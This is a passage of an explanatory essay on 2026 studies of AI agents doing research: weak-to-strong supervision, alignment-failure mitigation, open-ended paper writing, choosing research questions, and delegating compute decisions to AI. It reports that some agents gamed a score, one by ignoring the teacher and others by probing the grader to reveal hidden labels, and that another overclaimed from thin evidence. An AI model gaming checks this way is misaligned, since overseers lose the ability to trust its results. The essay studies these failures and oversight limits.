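In two other studies, researchers at Anthropic and their collaborators let agents carry out whole projects. The first, published in April 2026, concerned a problem in AI safety: how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is weaker. It stands in for the problem that people would face in supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a small model to label which of two chatbot replies was better, and a larger model as the student. They measured how much of the gap between the two a training method could close:

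*gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's score if trained on correct labels − teacher's score)*

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels would be right 80% of the time, a student that reaches 75% has recovered three quarters of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing results and code through a forum, and recovered 97%. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000. The agents chose which experiments to run. In early trials, the researchers had found that a fixed sequence of steps made the agents perform worse, because it led them to run full-scale tests of ideas that a small experiment could have ruled out.

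Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, described proposing research directions as the only meaningful role that people had played, but that role was broad. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the team deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, built the score, and gave each agent a different, vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. Without assigned starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the two researchers had.

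People also had to catch cheating. On a mathematics version of the task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and gave that answer instead. Other agents changed one answer at a time and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the hidden labels. Wen and colleagues disqualified these entries, but they had not predicted any of the tricks.

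The agents' best method also worked on new data, recovering 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made results worse in coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the more successful methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's own training system, it improved the result by only half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they applied it badly. They also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the data and models the agents worked with. Letting agents check their scores without limit encourages this, since it gives them little reason to test whether an idea works elsewhere.

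### Twenty-eight researchers who could not try again

In the second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to find training methods that would reduce each of ten kinds of model misbehavior, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once without making the model worse at general tasks. The researchers hid one benchmark for each kind of misbehavior from the agents.

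The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score, with the least progress on flattery and the most on exploiting loopholes in a task. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on the hidden benchmark, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. For all seven failures the people worked on, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the agents and the people worked under very different conditions.

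| | Researchers | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 28 people, each with a paper on the failure in question | Five agents per failure, running Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Up to 48 hours |
| Attempts | 30 ideas across seven failures | Roughly 150 methods for each failure |
| Results seen along the way | None | A score after every attempt |

The number of attempts alone would give the agents a large advantage. Suppose the quality of people's and agents' ideas followed the same bell curve. The best of 150 independent ideas would be more than 2.6 standard deviations above average, while the best of four, about the number of human ideas for each failure, would be only 1.0 above. The agents could also learn from each attempt. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the benchmarks and left the model's general abilities intact. A researcher who saw that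 result would probably have changed something and tried again.

Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%. These figures compare the best method from each automated run with the average human idea. The best human idea did far better than 20%, and the agents' best method outscored it by only about a fifth. Anthropic and Chen and colleagues both say they do not regard the study as a direct comparison with people. They take it as evidence for dividing the work, with agents finding promising methods and people refining them.

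In a second experiment in the same study, Chen and colleagues gave 30 new runs a human-written idea to start from and let another 30 choose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well, whereas in the April study, starting points supplied by people helped a great deal. The April starting points were vague and different for each agent, so they helped mainly by keeping the agents from all doing the same thing. The August ones were specific, untested ideas, and a search that tries 150 methods soon stops depending on any one of them. The August agents also ran a newer model and began with a shared survey of the literature, which may have provided some of the benefit of a human-written starting point. In single runs on flattery, removing that survey reduced the share of the gap closed from 29% to 21%.

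The agents still tended to use similar methods. For flattery, 98% of their methods used one published technique, in which the model trains on its own unflattering answers. People were not obviously more original. An AI judge rated the novelty of the human ideas on flattery at 36 out of 100, compared with 39 for the agents' winning method. When the researchers accepted only methods that the judge considered novel, the new winning method scored 64 for novelty but did worse than the earlier winner in a separate test of the model's behaviour in conversation.

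Chen and colleagues also revisited whether such methods work on commercial models. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving the training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, and closed 65% of the gap. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. This is much more encouraging than the April result. However, the 65% comes from the same kind of automated audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to score better on, and they did not check whether the improvement would last through further training.

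### Two questions with no score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), a group led from Princeton University, gave an AI agent research questions with no score to optimize in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the main questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. The agent tried to answer each question and write its own paper, which the original researchers then graded. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agent could not look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

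The first question was whether a language model's persona can be broken into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's internal weights. The second was how to build an alarm that can detect, without the correct answers, when a model for analysing tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 through OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold (software that runs a model in a loop, gives it tools and manages its memory). Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, separate GPU credits and full web access.

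Both papers failed. On a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave the first a 2 and the second a 1.

The agents began well. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas, and they ran hundreds of experiments and repaired broken GPU set-ups with almost no help. They went wrong when interpreting the results. The agent working on personas had planned to spend about 42 hours exploring and to compare three methods. It tried the first, saw some positive results and dropped the other two after five hours. The agent working on the alarm considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly because of small tests with artificial data. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of trying another approach, it wrote a paper arguing that the kind of alarm it had been asked for could not work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

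The agents also had plenty of warning. They could send drafts to AI reviewers, and their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance. Its reviews mixed many of the criticisms that the human graders later made with minor complaints, and the agents gave them all about equal weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims without reconsidering the approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and both papers ran over the conference's page limit, which would have led to automatic rejection.

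These agents behaved better in one respect than those in the April study. They gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to cheat. The agents also had less to gain by cheating, because they had no score to raise.

### Was the scaffold to blame?

A reader of *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) objected that the experiment had tested the OpenClaw scaffold as well as the model. Keeping track of a long-term goal, managing a budget and deciding when work is good enough may depend on the scaffold. A bug in OpenClaw also forced the researchers to reset the agent 14 times in one run and five times in the other, and the agent lost some of its memory each time.

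To test this possibility, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol on Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and got much the same result. The new agent did better in finding a real dataset to work with, but its experiments were again too small to support its conclusions, and it made no original contribution. It mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused.

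The second run makes it unlikely that a fault in OpenClaw explains the failures, but a much better scaffold might still help. When Jaffe and Sherburn forced Opus 5.0 to keep thinking while it waited for results, it began to write down predictions and to list in advance what would make it abandon an experiment, habits that the agents at Princeton needed. The change seemed to make Opus 5.0 about 1.4 times as efficient, though the interval (0.86 to 2.18) is wide enough that there may have been no improvement.

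Other features of the study might have made the agents look worse than they were. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kapoor and Narayanan are well known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design. The original authors had also spent months on their papers and used far more GPU time, but the agents did not use all the resources they were given, which weakens this explanation. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail at such work, but the failures in this study were clear.

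### Why the results differ

Three of these studies used Opus 4.8, so better models don't explain why their results differ. On *TasteVal*, it was about as efficient as the best expert. In the August study, it found methods that beat 28 researchers' untested ideas. In the Princeton study, it produced two papers that the graders firmly rejected.

The main difference is probably that the agent in the August study had a score to work from. After half an hour of training, it could see whether an idea had failed and by how much. It didn't have to judge whether a failed idea deserved another chance, because the leaderboard showed which methods were worth building on. An agent that gives up on ideas too quickly can still do well under these conditions, since it will try 149 others.

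At Princeton, the agents had to decide whether a failed experiment had refuted the hypothesis or had been too small. The AI reviewers told them the papers were poor, but a rejection with a long list of complaints doesn't show which change would help most. Mistakes about what a result meant therefore built up over several days. The *TasteVal* tasks with a hidden metric fall in between. The models knew what kind of result to produce but had to work out how to measure it, and they did about half as well.

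If the research director at the laboratory with the error-prone model asks agents like these to halve the number of wrong answers on a certain test, they can probably find a good method sooner than her staff could, as long as somebody checks that they haven't exploited the test. But if she asks them why the model guesses when it doesn't know, they may run 50 competent experiments and then give a confident answer that the results don't support.

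Researchers disagree about how much this limits AI progress. Wen and colleagues expect that designing good measurements will become the hard part of alignment research, and that agents can then do much of the rest. They also suggest that trying many different ideas may matter more than taste. Kapoor and Narayanan expect rapid progress on goals that are easy to measure, such as making models run faster, but doubt that this will lead to explosive progress in all areas. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the work at leading laboratories is open-ended.

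Kirgis and colleagues' results may also be out of date, and they planned to repeat their experiment with newer models. Opus 5.5 is nearly three times as efficient as Opus 4.8 on *TasteVal*. But higher efficiency on *TasteVal* is only weak evidence that newer models would write better papers, because Opus 4.8 roughly matched the best expert on that measure and still failed in the experiment.

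## How well AI chooses which problem to study

In all of those tests, including the one by Jaffe and Sherburn, people had already chosen the problem. Choosing a problem is harder to test, because a computer can't score a question the way it scores a trained model. The groups that tried in 2026 first had to define a good choice, and their definitions differed. Fujimura used reviewers' opinions of the finished papers, *IdeaTaste* used what human researchers did next, and two political scientists used the best-known work of a senior colleague.

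### Letting an agent find its own question

In Fujimura's study, from October 2026, a person set only the area: societal problems that an agent could study with open data. The agent ran OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and had a laptop for its experiments. It had 12 hours to find a question, carry out the study and draft a paper. Its instructions described how to find the question:

1. Write down the first three questions that come to mind. They stay in the running, but they can score no more than 2 out of 5 for being non-obvious.
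2. List at least six technologies that first became possible around 2024 or later. For each, look outside computer science for people who could not make some judgement without it, check that public data exist, and write at least twelve questions in all.
3. Repair or discard a question if the new technology is only decoration, if somebody has already applied it to the same problem, if the answer follows from definitions, or if no public data could show whether the AI's judgements are right. Discard it too if the technology is out of reach or if no answer would change anybody's decision.
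4. Search for earlier work on the best five, briefly try out the best three, and score every candidate on seven qualities.
5. Send the best five to a different AI model for criticism, without revealing the scores.
6. Choose the highest total for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability, after narrowing any question that looks too hard to carry out.

These rules contain much human judgement about what makes a question worth asking. The agent still had to apply them, and nothing enforced its checks. One agent kept a question about weather forecasts even though it had acknowledged in its notes that somebody could have studied the mathematics before 2024.

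Across five runs, the agents wrote 77 candidate questions in nine fields, from energy to cultural heritage, and took between 33 and 72 minutes per run to choose one. The critic raised more than 20 points in every run. The agents accepted most of them and often changed what they measured, but they never changed their choice of question in response.

| Question the agent chose | Answer in its paper |
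|---|---|
| Do corrections to yearly satellite data make it easier to spot gains and losses of US tree cover? | Not consistently |
| How much do published forecast summaries reveal about the chance that several places will be too hot at once? | Little, unless they include further statistics |
| Does revisiting the same places give a better estimate of changes in Swiss crop diversity? | Yes, but assuming no change was more accurate still |
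| Does the choice of training locations help a map to show small wetlands? | It helped satellite data in the planned test, but not reliably across mapping projects |
| Do satellite data help to match wetlands that flood in similar ways? | Not established, because scrambled data did about as well |

All five agents finished without any research advice from people. Two other AI models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, then reviewed each paper twice. They judged the papers to be at or near workshop level and mostly below the level of a leading venue. On average, they scored the papers 3.0 and 2.2 out of 5 for novelty, and the questions themselves 3.2 and 3.4. In 19 of the 20 reviews, they found the main answer partly predictable from the design. This is a criticism of the choice of question, since better execution would not have helped. In the tree-cover study, for example, the correction was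 unlikely to make much difference because there was little to correct.

People have not yet graded the papers, and nobody has checked these AI reviewers' scores against human decisions. *IdeaTaste* cites work in which AI judges disagreed with experts about novelty and rated unsound ideas as sound. The low novelty scores are probably not peculiar to one model, because a third model, Claude Opus 5.5, gave the first drafts similar scores. But a wetlands specialist might rate these questions higher or lower than the reviewers did.

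The agents also tended to choose the same data, although none could see another's work. All five listed AlphaEarth, a set of numerical summaries of satellite images, and four used it in the study they chose. The last two used the same inventory of US wetlands. Fujimura suspects that the instructions are partly responsible, since few resources are new, public and easy to check all at once. Fujimura changed the plan after seeing three results, deciding to count an earlier pilot run and cancelling the final run, and disclosed both changes.

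### How much the wording of the area matters

Instructions that let agents choose their own research question may still largely determine which one they choose. Fujimura developed the system over 13 earlier runs, changing the instructions each time, and recorded how the agents' proposals changed with them.

| Area given in the instructions | What the agent proposed | Study it chose |
|---|---|---|
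| None | Two questions in mathematics | A variant of the birthday problem, a classical exercise in probability |
| Computer science, written for future AI researchers | 16 of 19 questions about AI behaviour or how research is done | Do AI agents check less when results support their hypothesis? |
| Computer science, written for people in the field | 11 of 15 about computer systems, none about AI | A way of ranking documents in a search |
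| Any field, with a suggestion to look at societal problems | 14 of 15 about societal problems | Monitoring of long-lasting chemicals in drinking water |

The agent given no research area finished in about 12 minutes, though it had three hours. This is weak evidence that an AI left entirely to itself picks trivial problems, because it was one run, with an earlier model and no procedure for choosing a question. The agent may only have been doing as little as the instructions required.

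A later agent had storage and running-time limits, and 7 of its 15 questions were about compression, caching and similar ways of saving resources. It seems to have drawn these topics from its own working conditions. Fujimura then removed the restriction to computer science and added a sentence suggesting research on societal problems. The next agent, running the same model, proposed questions almost entirely about societal problems, and none of its questions resembled those of the previous two runs.

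The added sentence may not be the only cause of the improvement. The same revision also added an instruction not to take topics from the agent's resource limits and changed the intended readers, and Fujimura never tried removing the field without adding the suggestion. The choice of model also mattered. GPT-6.1 Sol had proposed no questions about Japanese institutions and data, but 14 of the 15 proposed by its replacement, Claude Opus 5.5, were about them.

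A research director who tells a system to "make our models more trustworthy" can probably greatly change which questions it chooses by adding one sentence. She can also change them without meaning to, for example by mentioning engineers as the readers rather than customers, and she might never see the questions that the other wording would have produced.

### New methods for old questions

Research agents usually start from existing papers. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) studied what agents add to those papers. They gave agents sets of five related papers, let most of the agents search for more, and collected 219,655 ideas across 12 fields, from medicine to sociology. The agents were instructed to produce novel ideas, in one case ideas "very innovative and unlike anything seen before".

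Only 10.5% of the ideas posed a question that was not in the five papers, while 90.4% introduced a new method. The agents nearly always kept the existing question in engineering and the natural sciences. They asked new questions much more often in sociology and business, where new events keep raising them.

These figures don't show that people would have asked more new questions, because Tang and Yang compared the ideas with the five starting papers and not with the questions people asked next. They did compare how far agents and people moved from the starting papers. On a scale of difference in meaning, the agents' ideas were 0.322 away from those papers, and later human papers that cited at least one of them were 0.410 away. Some of the gap is probably because an agent began with all five papers, while a person might have cited one of them in passing.

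Four of the five models were small ones that anyone can download, and the fifth, GPT-5.4, was well behind the best models of late 2026. GPT-5.4 stayed even closer to the starting papers than the small models did, so stronger models don't always move further from them. Tang and Yang also estimated the ideas' likely impact from citations to the most similar human papers. By this measure, GPT-5.4 roughly equalled later human work, while the small models fell short. The estimate is a poor guide to any single idea, though, because its correlation with actual citations was only 0.155 when they tested it on human papers.

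### Guessing what researchers will do next

*IdeaTaste*, a November 2026 benchmark from a group led by Carnegie Mellon University, tests how well AI agents choose research questions in four areas of computer science: systems for machine learning, code generation, automated research, and world models, which are learned simulations of an environment. The researchers gave the agents the literature up to the end of 2025 and had each write a proposal. They then compared more than 90,000 proposals with 11,566 papers that people released between January and August 2026, so no one had to judge which questions were good.

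The researchers compared the AI's ideas with human papers by measuring how much the earlier papers cited by each overlapped. They also had an AI judge compare the ideas in five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. The judge gave more weight to the parts on which human papers seldom agree. Two people in the same field rarely have the same idea, so it would be unreasonable to expect a perfect score. The researchers also compared the human papers with one another and used that result as the human level.

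On average, the agents reached about 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas. No group of proposals reached half the human level on either measure. The human level comes from thousands of papers and most groups had only 300 proposals, but making some groups up to 17 times larger did not close the gap.

*IdeaTaste* concludes that agents are better at finding the directions a community works on than at turning them into concrete approaches. The agents did match people's problems much more often than people's approaches, but so did other people, because an approach is more specific than a problem. The agents' problems were also very unlike the ones people chose. In machine-learning systems, 28% of the human papers shared a problem with another human paper, but only 7% to 12% shared one with a proposal from Llama 4 Scout and 1% to 2% with a proposal from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, depending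 on what the agents knew about the field.

When DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents doing automated research could choose freely, they worked on 36 different tasks, while people covered 200 in the same number of papers. The agents covered 125 when researchers assigned each one a topic, and 192 when they could also see one another's earlier proposals. Much of the variety therefore came from topics the researchers had chosen.

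### Is a matching idea a good one?

A research director might not want a system that scored 100% on this test, because it would keep proposing work that other laboratories were about to publish. *IdeaTaste* counts weak papers as well as strong ones because each records a direction somebody chose. Some of those people had help from AI.

To find out whether unusual proposals were also worse, the researchers asked eleven experienced reviewers to rate 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without being told which were which. These are the average scores out of 100:

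| | 2026 papers | All AI proposals | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 50 | 39 | 14 | 51 |
| Contribution | 54 | 45 | 18 | 64 |
| Feasibility | 75 | 64 | 55 | 67 |
| Expected success | 71 | 50 | 36 | 62 |
| Overall | 49 | 39 | 23 | 47 |

Llama 4 Scout matched more human ideas than any other model, but reviewers rated its proposals lowest. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer, yet reviewers thought its proposals would contribute more than the human papers did. The review covered only 16 proposals per model, so the exact scores are uncertain. Still, these results make it hard to treat a match with human ideas as a sign of a good choice of problem.

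Across all six models, the proposals did worst on expected success, scoring 20 points below the papers. The gap was 26 points for proposals that resembled no human paper and 15 for the rest. The researchers take this as a sign that the unusual proposals were weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. They may be right on average, but a reviewer had good reason to think the papers more feasible whatever their subject, because the papers described finished work and nobody had tried the proposals. On the overall rating, the unusual proposals trailed the papers by 11 points, the same as the other proposals.

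Prejudice against AI work could also have lowered the scores. The reviewers were not told where each proposal came from, but they labelled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated, along with 39% of the human papers.

The results are also weak evidence about the best systems. Besides Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters and K2 Horizon. Several of these are small, and none is among the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Within this group, newer models did not match people better. The two trained before 2026 reached about 26% of the human level on ideas and the four later ones 14%, even though the later ones might have seen some of the 2026 papers in training. A stronger model might match people less but choose better problems, and this benchmark alone could not show that.

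### Against a leading political scientist

A tougher test compares AI's questions with ones that a field already admires. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) built such a test, SnyderBench, from highly cited papers by Jim Snyder, who studies American politics and once supervised Hall. It covers 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2.

Each model read summaries of 22 Snyder papers as examples of good taste. It then had 15 attempts to propose a study with an important question about American politics and a design that could establish cause and effect. The models produced more than 260 usable proposals. AI graders and doctoral candidates in American politics compared the proposals with shortened versions of Snyder's papers, without knowing which was which. They picked the design that would answer its question more convincingly and the study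 that would teach more about something important, assuming nobody yet knew the answers.

On design, GPT-4 beat Snyder's papers in only 9% of comparisons, and almost every model released before 2026 did badly. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, which can't separate the policy's effects from those of other differences between the states. Almost all the models released from January 2026 onwards did better than Snyder's papers. They looked for natural experiments, in which an accident or an arbitrary rule decides who is affected. For example, a very close election decides almost at random which party governs.

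The graders considered the AI proposals' questions substantially less valuable than Snyder's, including many that came with excellent designs. Even recent models mostly did worse than Snyder on this measure.

The comparison probably favors the models on research design and Snyder on choice of questions. Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, and political scientists have since become much stricter about cause and effect, so a model trained on recent work has an advantage. Snyder's questions are among the most successful of a long career. Snyder presumably also had ideas that went nowhere, but the test leaves those out while including the models' weaker attempts. A question may also look important today partly because so many people took it up after Snyder asked it.

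The human graders did not agree consistently about which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest that models may not yet have learned what makes a political question important, or that the quality of a question may not be a meaningful idea in a field like theirs, in which case there is no standard for a model to meet. They wonder whether a good question is what Alex Imas might call a "relational good", something people value because a person made it. But the graders were not told whether a person or a model had written each question, so this could explain the result only if they could often tell.

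The models' losses can reflect a real difference in appeal even when graders often disagree. Suppose two graders each prefer Snyder's question in 60% of comparisons, but their choices are independent because they are swayed by different things. They will both choose Snyder's question in 36% of comparisons and the model's in 16%, so they will agree 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from coin tosses. Snyder would still win clearly on average. Such a result can support the claim that the models' questions were less appealing overall, but it does very little to help a model decide which of its own questions to drop.

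### Problems that people had already posed

AI's most impressive results in the autumn of 2026 were on problems that people had chosen long before. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. The newsletter *AI #196* reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

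A proof that long must have required many intermediate results that nobody had asked for, and choosing those takes judgement. But they were subgoals, useful if they helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians already considered worth proving.

*First Proof* (2026), a set of ten research-level questions for testing AI, divides mathematical research into creating and selecting questions, developing theories to approach them, and proving the answers. It tests only the last, which it calls the most well-specified and most measurable. The autumn's proofs are overwhelming evidence of skill at answering questions, but they don't show whether Claude would have thought of the Riemann hypothesis in 1859 or noticed that it mattered.

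A discovery that nobody asked for could be evidence of skill at choosing problems, but only if the AI decided for itself where to look and what to follow up. Suppose a company had hundreds of AI agents search DNA databases, and they found an unknown family of enzymes. If a biologist had told the agents which kind of gene to examine, the discovery would be no better evidence of this skill than Claude's proof is. Even if the agents had made that choice themselves, it would be too soon to judge how valuable the choice was until somebody learned what the enzymes did.

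Fujimura kept a record of what people told the research agents, which is the only way readers can check how much guidance the agents received. After the opening instructions, the agents received 12 messages telling them to resume after reaching a usage limit, two telling them to resume after other stops, and five that passed on an AI review.

### What a fair test would need

Suppose a research director wants to know whether an AI system would choose her team's next question better than the team would. She needs to compare proposals from both, written for the same purpose and with the same background material and preparation time. Comparing the system's proposals with famous papers wouldn't show this, because her team's proposals would probably be weaker than those papers too.

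In 2024, Si, Yang and Hashimoto compared AI research ideas with experts' ideas in a study involving more than 100 researchers who work on language. As Fujimura recounts, judges found the AI ideas more novel than the experts' and slightly less feasible. In a follow-up the next year, people carried out ideas from both sides, and the AI advantage disappeared. Judging proposals alone can therefore favor ideas that only sound good. Carrying out the ideas takes far more work, but the director could choose a few at random from each side to test.

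She would also need judges who don't know which work came from an AI, unlike the graders in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The reviewers who recognised 86% of the AI proposals showed that hiding the source is not always enough. Having one person rewrite everything in the same style might help.

Judges can agree more than Hall and Myers found if someone organises them to do so. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a test in which models judge pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test includes only judgements they held with strong confidence. Estimated agreement between people on the remaining 92 pairs was 77%. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60%, which is barely distinguishable from guessing with so few pairs.

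That is useful evidence that experts share some standards and that Fable 5 had not fully learned them. But the experts agreed partly because the method left out cases they were unsure about, and a new direction for a field is likely to be one of those cases. Experts can also come to agree in a discussion because one of them argues better than the rest.

In *HybridQuestion* (2026), AI agents and human experts largely agreed on the ten major breakthroughs of 2025 but diverged noticeably on the ten grand questions for 2026. *HybridQuestion* concludes that judging future directions still requires people. The divergence alone doesn't establish that, because nobody yet knew whose questions would turn out better. The breakthroughs were also easier to identify, because other scientists had had a chance to praise them in print before the agents named them.

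Some tests avoid relying on opinion by asking for a prediction. *TastyBench* tests whether models can predict, before anyone tries an approach, if it will yield insights or improvements. Events can eventually prove such a prediction right or wrong, but this may take a long time. The newsletter Humane Ingenuity gives the example of Benoît Mandelbrot's 1967 paper "How Long Is the Coast of Britain?", whose title sounds like a question with an answer one could look up. A panel that had seen only the title might well have ranked it last, but the measured length depends on how closely one looks, and the question opened a new field of mathematics.

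Even after decades, judges might disagree about which results were worth having. The director can reduce this disagreement by stating a purpose. Judges may never all agree on which question is best, but they would have much less to argue about if asked which study would do most to prevent harm from wrong medical answers. The test would then measure how well the system chooses for that purpose, and people would remain responsible for the purpose.

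If the judges still disagreed, showing them the same proposals again a few months later would help explain why. Judges who changed their minds half the time would have no stable preference for a system to learn, while those who stuck to their choices but differed from one another would want different things from research. A system could learn what each of them wanted, but skill at choosing questions would not settle whose wishes should count.

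## Who decides how compute, money and laboratory time are spent

Even when judges agree that two questions are worth studying, a laboratory may have the resources for only one. Chips training one model can't train another at the same time, and an hour on an electron microscope can't be spent on two samples. Each funded project displaces another, so someone or something has to choose between them. This is probably the most practical argument that research will always need direction.

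The argument still holds if research becomes cheaper. Anthropic reports that working with highly capable models has given its employees far more ideas, tools and simulations "than we have the capacity to pursue". More chips would let the company pursue more of them, but AI agents can probably write proposals faster than anyone can build data centres.

*Research acceleration*, a September 2026 report from OpenAI, shows how quickly GPUs can move between projects. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of early evidence that it might be dangerously good at hacking. Over the next week, the number of GPUs assigned to Astra-class models in one type of training fell by 59.2%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the loss. Other projects had presumably been waiting for the chips.

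The argument shows that something has to allocate resources, but it need not be a person. A queue can allocate chips to whoever asks first, and a lottery or an auction could also allocate them. In *SwarmResearch* (2026), an AI agent allocates the search effort. It can launch up to 25 search agents, a limit set by people, and it decides which earlier work each one starts from. Its instructions require it to concentrate effort on promising ideas but forbid it to tell the search agents what to try.

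### The right to decide and control over the decision

Whoever owns the chips normally has the right to decide how to use them. The owner can pass that right to a research director, who can pass some of it to an AI system. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain why people with formal authority, the right to decide, often lack real authority, which is effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders have limited control over a company's board, the top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

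In their model, a subordinate looks for a good project and recommends one. The superior may also investigate, and if she learns enough, she picks the project she likes best. Otherwise she accepts the recommendation, because she would risk choosing something worse by herself. Her expected gain is:

*gain = E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of her investigation*

Here *B* is the value to her of the best project, *E* is the chance that she learns enough to choose it, *e* is the chance that the subordinate learns enough to recommend a project, and *α* is the share of *B* that she can expect from the subordinate's favourite project.

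Suppose the subordinate is an AI system. The director learns enough in 20% of cases and the system in 90%, and the system's preferred option gives her 80% of *B*, the most she could have had. The system's choice then prevails in 72% of cases (0.8 × 0.9), although she could overrule it each time. Before the cost of investigating, she gets about 78% of *B*. It is sensible for her to sign proposals she hasn't investigated, because she would get only 20% if she refused, but this makes a director's signature poor evidence that she made the decision.

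Aghion and Tirole show that a superior is more likely to approve proposals without checking them when she has many subordinates or little time. Both conditions apply to a director with hundreds of fast AI agents.

They also argue that a superior may have reason to surrender the right to decide, because a subordinate whom nobody can overrule has more incentive to investigate. This reason is weaker for an AI system, because its operators can decide how much compute it spends on investigating, and it probably won't reduce its effort when they reject its proposals. A laboratory may therefore lose little initiative by keeping formal authority over its agents, but its director still has too little time to use that authority well.

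### When delegating beats deciding

Economists often use a simpler model to compare deciding with delegating. Suppose the director at the laboratory with the error-prone AI model has to choose what share of next month's compute to spend on reducing factual errors, with the rest going to making the AI model faster. The best share is somewhere between 0 and 1, and her loss is the square of the difference between that share and the one she chooses.

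If she has no idea which share is best, and every value is equally likely, she should choose 0.5. Her expected loss is then the variance of the best share, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. An AI system knows the best share but always adds a bias, *b*, perhaps because progress on factual errors is easier to measure. Delegating costs her *b*². She should therefore delegate if:

*b² < 1/12, or b < 0.29*

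A system that always gave factual errors 20 percentage points too much would cost her only 0.04, about half as much as deciding uninformed. (The model ignores the fact that a share can't exceed 1, which would make delegating slightly cheaper still.) The more she knows, the less bias she should accept:

| What the director knows about the best share | Expected loss if she decides | Delegating is better if the bias is below |
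|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.083 | 0.29 |
| It is between 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.013 | 0.12 |
| It is between 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.0008 | 0.03 |

The model makes delegation look better than it often is, because the system in it always knows the right answer. If the system makes random mistakes, their variance adds to the loss from delegating. With a bias of 0.2 and a typical random error of 0.25, that loss would be about 0.10, and the director should decide for herself. Some agents manage resources badly. Those tested by Kirgis and colleagues, for instance, gave up with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

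The director has only two options in the model, but in practice she could also ask the system for advice. If it reported honestly and she knew its bias, she could subtract the bias and lose nothing. But she will rarely know the bias exactly, and a system that expected her to correct for it might exaggerate.

Squaring may also greatly understate losses. One project that damages the company's systems could do more harm than a hundred slightly poor allocations, and the model doesn't account for such a project. It also assigns no value to people making the decision themselves, which matters most to Heidari and Mohseni.

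Bias is a bigger problem when the same system makes many decisions. Suppose the director makes 100 allocations without knowing the best share for any of them. Some of her choices will be too high and others too low, so her average error will typically be about 0.03. A system with a bias of 0.1 would do much better on each allocation, but its errors would all be in the same direction, so its average error would still be 0.1. The laboratory's resources would steadily shift towards whatever its bias favoured, even though every decision would look like an improvement.

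### Fifty projects and ten reviews

A director can run out of time to review proposals before the laboratory runs out of compute. Suppose the laboratory has about 143 GPUs running continuously, which provide 1,000 GPU-days a week. That is enough for 50 projects that need 20 GPU-days each. If the director can properly judge ten proposals a week and approves them all, they use 200 GPU-days. The other 80% of the compute stands idle unless 40 more projects start without her review. If she rejects half the proposals she reads, the idle share rises to 90%.

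She could fund bigger projects. Ten projects of 100 GPU-days each would use all the compute, and she could examine every one. This would suit a laboratory that trains large models but would be wasteful for one that mostly needs small tests.

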